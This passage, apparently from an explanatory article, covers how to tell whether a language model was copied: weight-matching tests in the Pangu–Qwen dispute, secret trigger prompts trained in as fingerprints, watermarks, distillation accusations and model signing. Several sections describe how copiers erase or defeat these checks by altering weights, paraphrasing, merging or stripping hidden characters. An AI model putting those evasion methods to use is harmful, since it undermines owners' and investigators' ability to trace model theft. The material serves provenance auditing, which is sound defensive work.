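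The test first takes the words that both models know and finds the rotation that best turns one table into the other. It then looks for the one-to-one pairing of channels that best fits this rotation and gives the fit a score. The score is close to the number of channels if the tables match and much smaller if they don't. Because the test picks the best of all possible pairings, it multiplies the probability of a chance match by the number of pairings:

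p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

Here n is the number of channels, n! is the number of ways to pair them, and c is the score. For a model with 896 channels, the score has to exceed about 102 to be meaningful. One of Zhang's test models scored 326, which gives a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

That test model was a small Qwen model. Zhang replaced its word table with a new one that had a different vocabulary, then continued training. After 1.6 billion tokens (words and word fragments), the test found nothing. After 4.8 billion, the test matched all 896 channels correctly, because the new table had adapted to the inherited layers. Pangu's vocabulary also differs from Qwen's, so this result is directly relevant to the dispute.

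Adding noise does not hide a copy either. When Zhang added as much random noise to a Qwen model's word table as there was signal, the model's score on a standard knowledge test fell from 50 percent to 27 percent, barely better than guessing. But the channel match stayed at 99.8 percent of the maximum.

The tiny probabilities rule out coincidence but not every innocent explanation. Zhang trained four small models from two random starting points on two sets of data. Models matched when they shared a starting point, even if their training data differed, but not when they shared only the data. Two companies' models could therefore match without copying if both companies used identical code, dimensions and random seed, though this is very unlikely for Huawei and Alibaba. The test is also symmetrical, so it cannot show who copied whom. Release dates have to settle that, and here they are clear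 because Qwen2.5 came out first, in 2024.

Zhang concluded that Pangu Pro MoE reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B. A later revision of the paper is more cautious. It lists Pangu among models of unclear origin and adds that the method is not designed to accuse anyone directly. The evidence as a whole makes reuse the most likely explanation, mainly because a similar training recipe could explain HonestAGI's curves but not the matching channels.

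Huawei has not withdrawn its denial, and no court or neutral body seems to have examined the case. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that lets anyone build on it if they keep the required notices. If Huawei did build on it, its main offence would be claiming to have trained its own model from scratch.

### Thirty-two secret prompts

Zhang's test needs both sets of weights. A company that runs a copied model as an online service never has to show its weights, so its accuser can only send the model questions and read the answers. To prepare for this, a developer can plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give particular odd answers to secret prompts that no ordinary user would type. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it probably descends from the developer's.

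Suppose there are 32 prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1 percent chance of giving the planted answer to each. The chance of exactly k matches is

P(k) = C(32, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99³²⁻ᵏ

where C(32, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 32. There are 10,518,300 ways to choose eight. Adding up the probabilities for eight matches or more gives 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in 1.2 billion.

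The test still works if later training has erased many of the planted answers:

| Share of planted answers that remain | Chance of 8 or more matches | Chance of 5 or more matches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 25% | 57% | 93% |
| 10% | 1% | 21% |
| None (unrelated model) | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 in 62,000 |

Lowering the threshold to five matches catches more altered copies. The risk of a false accusation, 1 in 62,000, is small enough if the developer tests one model that it already suspects for other reasons. But a developer that tested two million models from a public website would expect about 32 false accusations at that threshold. With a threshold of eight, the chance of even one would be about 1 in 600.

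The calculation assumes that the matches are independent, which the developer can largely ensure by drawing each planted answer at random from a list of 100 words. A model that has never seen the answers then has at most a 1 percent chance of matching on each prompt, whatever its quirks. If all 32 answers were "maple", a model with a habit of answering "maple" would match every time.

A developer must also show that it chose the prompts beforehand. Otherwise it could ask a rival's model 32 strange questions, write down the answers, and train its own model to repeat them. To guard against this suspicion, it can publish, before release, a hash of the list, which is a short code like the one proposed for TSMC's chip records. Chain&Hash, one of the best-known planting methods, uses a hash of the questions to pick the answers, so the developer can't choose them freely.

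The developer can use the full list for only one public accusation, because once it reveals the prompts to prove its case, anyone with a copy of the model can train it to answer them differently. The developer can make more accusations by revealing only some of the prompts each time, but each test then has fewer matches to count.

### What fine-tuning and merging erase

Researchers usually test a planted fingerprint by changing the model and measuring the share of secret prompts that still get the planted answer. The changes that matter most are fine-tuning on new examples, merging (blending the weights of two models), pruning (deleting some of the weights) and quantization, as in the miqu files.

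Quantizing a model does little to remove planted answers. They survived almost completely in *FPEdit*'s tests, and they also survived in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026). A thief who quantizes a model to smuggle it out therefore leaves most of the evidence in place.

Fine-tuning has a less consistent effect. *KinGuard* (2026) tested several methods after two rounds of fine-tuning on three public sets of 6,000, 15,000 and 52,000 examples. Chain&Hash lost every planted answer, and a method that uses special instructions gave unreliable results. Most models in *Prompt2Fingerprint* kept their fingerprints after similar training.

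Merging is worse for the simpler methods. *KinGuard* blended a marked Llama 2 model with one specialised in mathematics, and the fingerprints of the same two methods quickly disappeared, while those of its own method stayed near 100 percent. *FPEdit* (2025) found that its fingerprint weakened steadily as the share of an unmarked model in the blend grew. This makes sense because blending a marked model equally with a closely related one roughly halves the changes made by marking.

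*KinGuard* hides its fingerprint in a body of private knowledge that the model learns, whereas older methods use a few odd phrases. The model still answered every question correctly after 5 or 10 percent of the characters were randomly deleted, while methods based on exact phrases did worse. The bamboo slips served as a fingerprint in much the same way, though nobody seems to have planted them for that purpose. A company that wants to block fingerprint tests can filter out prompts that look like gibberish, but would find it harder to filter questions about ancient characters.

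These results deserve some scepticism, because each team tests its own method against its rivals' and reports that its own does best. Pruning results also conflict with the general ranking. *CTCC* (2025) found that ProFLingo, which held up well under fine-tuning and merging, did poorly after pruning of 10 or 20 percent of the weights. In *EverTracer* (2025), the hash-based method that fine-tuning defeated in other tests held up fairly consistently under pruning. No method has performed best under every attack in independent tests.

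The fine-tuning in these tests was also very light. The 52,000 examples come to 13 million tokens if they average 250 tokens each. According to HonestAGI, Huawei reported in its documentation that it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, a million times as many. A planted answer that survives fine-tuning on 13 million tokens could easily be lost during training on 13 trillion.

Weight comparisons have held up better against long retraining. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) correctly classified all 60 related and all 90 unrelated pairs, taking less than 30 seconds per comparison on a gaming graphics card. However, a test with a true false-positive rate of 3 percent would still have about a 6 percent chance of getting 90 unrelated pairs right, so a perfect score does not show that errors are rare. Some comparisons are less reliable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found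 two that scored clearly lower on some heavily fine-tuned models, while its own method's scores stayed close to 1.

A determined copier can also alter a model to defeat a particular test. *Independence Tests for Language Models* describes ways to change a copied model's weights so that an earlier comparison method fails to detect the relationship. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, lists MEraser, a tool built only to remove fingerprints. An investigator can see where a serial number was milled off a rifle, but a model whose fingerprint was removed may look like one that never had a fingerprint.

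### Distillation

A developer can also copy what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, the developer sends the original model (the teacher) many questions and trains another model (the student) on the answers. The student may have a different structure and a different random starting point, so comparing its weights with the teacher's does not show the copying. Planted prompts usually fail too, because the developer has no reason to include them in its questions.

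The remaining option is to test the models' outputs. Some tests compare how two models respond to the same ordinary prompts, and others search for special prompts that make the original model give an unusual answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) estimates how strongly a model's answers change in response to slight changes in the question, and uses the pattern as a fingerprint. The paper tests this approach and four earlier methods on 149 models, including distilled ones. Most of these methods only needed to send prompts to both models, but one also needed the original's weights to construct its prompts.

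Such tests can show that two models behave alike, but models can also behave alike because their developers trained them on similar data. Popular models wrote much of the text now on the public web. A developer who trains on that text has in effect distilled a little from all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

A watermark gives clearer evidence. In a common design, a secret key sorts the possible next tokens into "green" and "red" at each step, and the model slightly favours green. Ordinary text is about half green. If a student model trained on watermarked answers used green tokens 51 percent of the time, a million tokens of its output would contain about 510,000 green ones. That is 10,000 more than expected, or about 20 standard deviations, far more than chance could produce if the tokens were independent. However, the provider must have watermarked its answers from the start, and HonestAGI's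 paper notes that a copier can destroy the pattern by having another model paraphrase the text.

Hidden marks can also work in small numbers. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, put pairs of invisible characters into documents, one as a cue and the other as the reply. A model trained on the documents tended to produce the reply when it saw the cue. With only 40 marked documents, 4 percent of the total, the test detected 96.7 percent of the models that had used them, with no false positives. It compares the real mark with similar marks that the owner never published. Whatever the model, if it had not used the documents, the real mark would rank first out of 100 only 1 time in 100. A provider could mark its answers in the same way, but a distiller who suspected this could delete every invisible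 character with a few lines of code.

| Method | What the tester needs | Preparation before release | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Both weight files | None | Distillation, or a copier who never shares the weights |
| Secret prompts | The list, and answers from the suspect | Training the answers in | Heavy fine-tuning, merging, filters, distillation |
| Comparing answers | Answers from both models | None | Shared training data, which can look like copying |
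| Watermarked text | The key, and a lot of the suspect's text | Marking every answer | Paraphrasing, or mixing in much other text |

AI companies have nonetheless based their public accusations mostly on their own customer records. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid, but it published no test that outsiders could repeat. DeepSeek's researchers later wrote that they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages they had collected contained many of them. Either account would explain why a DeepSeek model sometimes sounded like ChatGPT.

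In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses and other details of the requests, and in some cases through information from other firms. Like a gun dealer's record of a buyer, this can be very good evidence of who asked the questions. It doesn't show what the companies did with the answers, and outsiders cannot check it.

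### Signed files and declared ancestors

Honest developers can save others this work by stating where a model came from. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's base model and say whether theirs is a fine-tuned, merged or quantized version, and it uses these statements to draw a family tree. But uploaders enter this information themselves and can leave it blank or lie. Comparing weights could catch some of the lies. At 30 seconds per pair, one gaming card could compare a new upload with 1,000 well-known models in just over eight hours. But if the test wrongly matched even one in 1,000 unrelated pairs, it would average one false alarm per upload.

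A matching hash shows that two files are identical. Hugging Face displays a hash for each large file, so anybody can make this comparison. That is enough to recognise an untouched copy of a leaked model, but a thief who changes a single weight gets a completely different hash.

A signature adds the name of whoever vouches for the file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that works on software security, released the first full version of its model-signing tool in April 2025. It works in four steps:

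1. The developer's computer calculates a hash of every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The developer signs the list with a secret key, or with a verified online identity that a public log records.
3. The developer publishes the signed list alongside the model.
4. A user recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature.

If every check passes, the user has exactly the files the developer signed, even if they came from a stranger's server. People who downloaded LLaMA from the 2023 torrent could have used a signature from Meta to check that nobody had tampered with the weights. The signature would not have stopped the leak, and it would have given people more reason to trust the leaked copy.

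A missing signature is weak evidence that a model was stolen. Suppose that 5 percent of honest developers sign their models and no thieves do. A missing signature then raises the odds of theft by a factor of only about 1.05 (1 ÷ 0.95). If 95 percent of honest developers signed, it would raise the odds by a factor of 20, which would be a good reason to look closer. But thieves would respond by signing too. They can sign the stolen weights with their own key, and the signature will pass every check because it shows who signed the file, not who trained the model.

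Records made during training would be harder to fake. Developers routinely save copies of a model as it trains, called checkpoints, and could publish a dated hash of each one without revealing the weights. A developer later accused of copying could show the checkpoints to an independent examiner, who would check that they matched the hashes. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and should not match anyone else's at any stage, whereas the earliest checkpoint of an upcycled model should match the original more closely than later ones do. Huawei could still offer its early Pangu checkpoints for examination, but without hashes published in 2025, the examiner would have to consider whether someone had made them afterwards.
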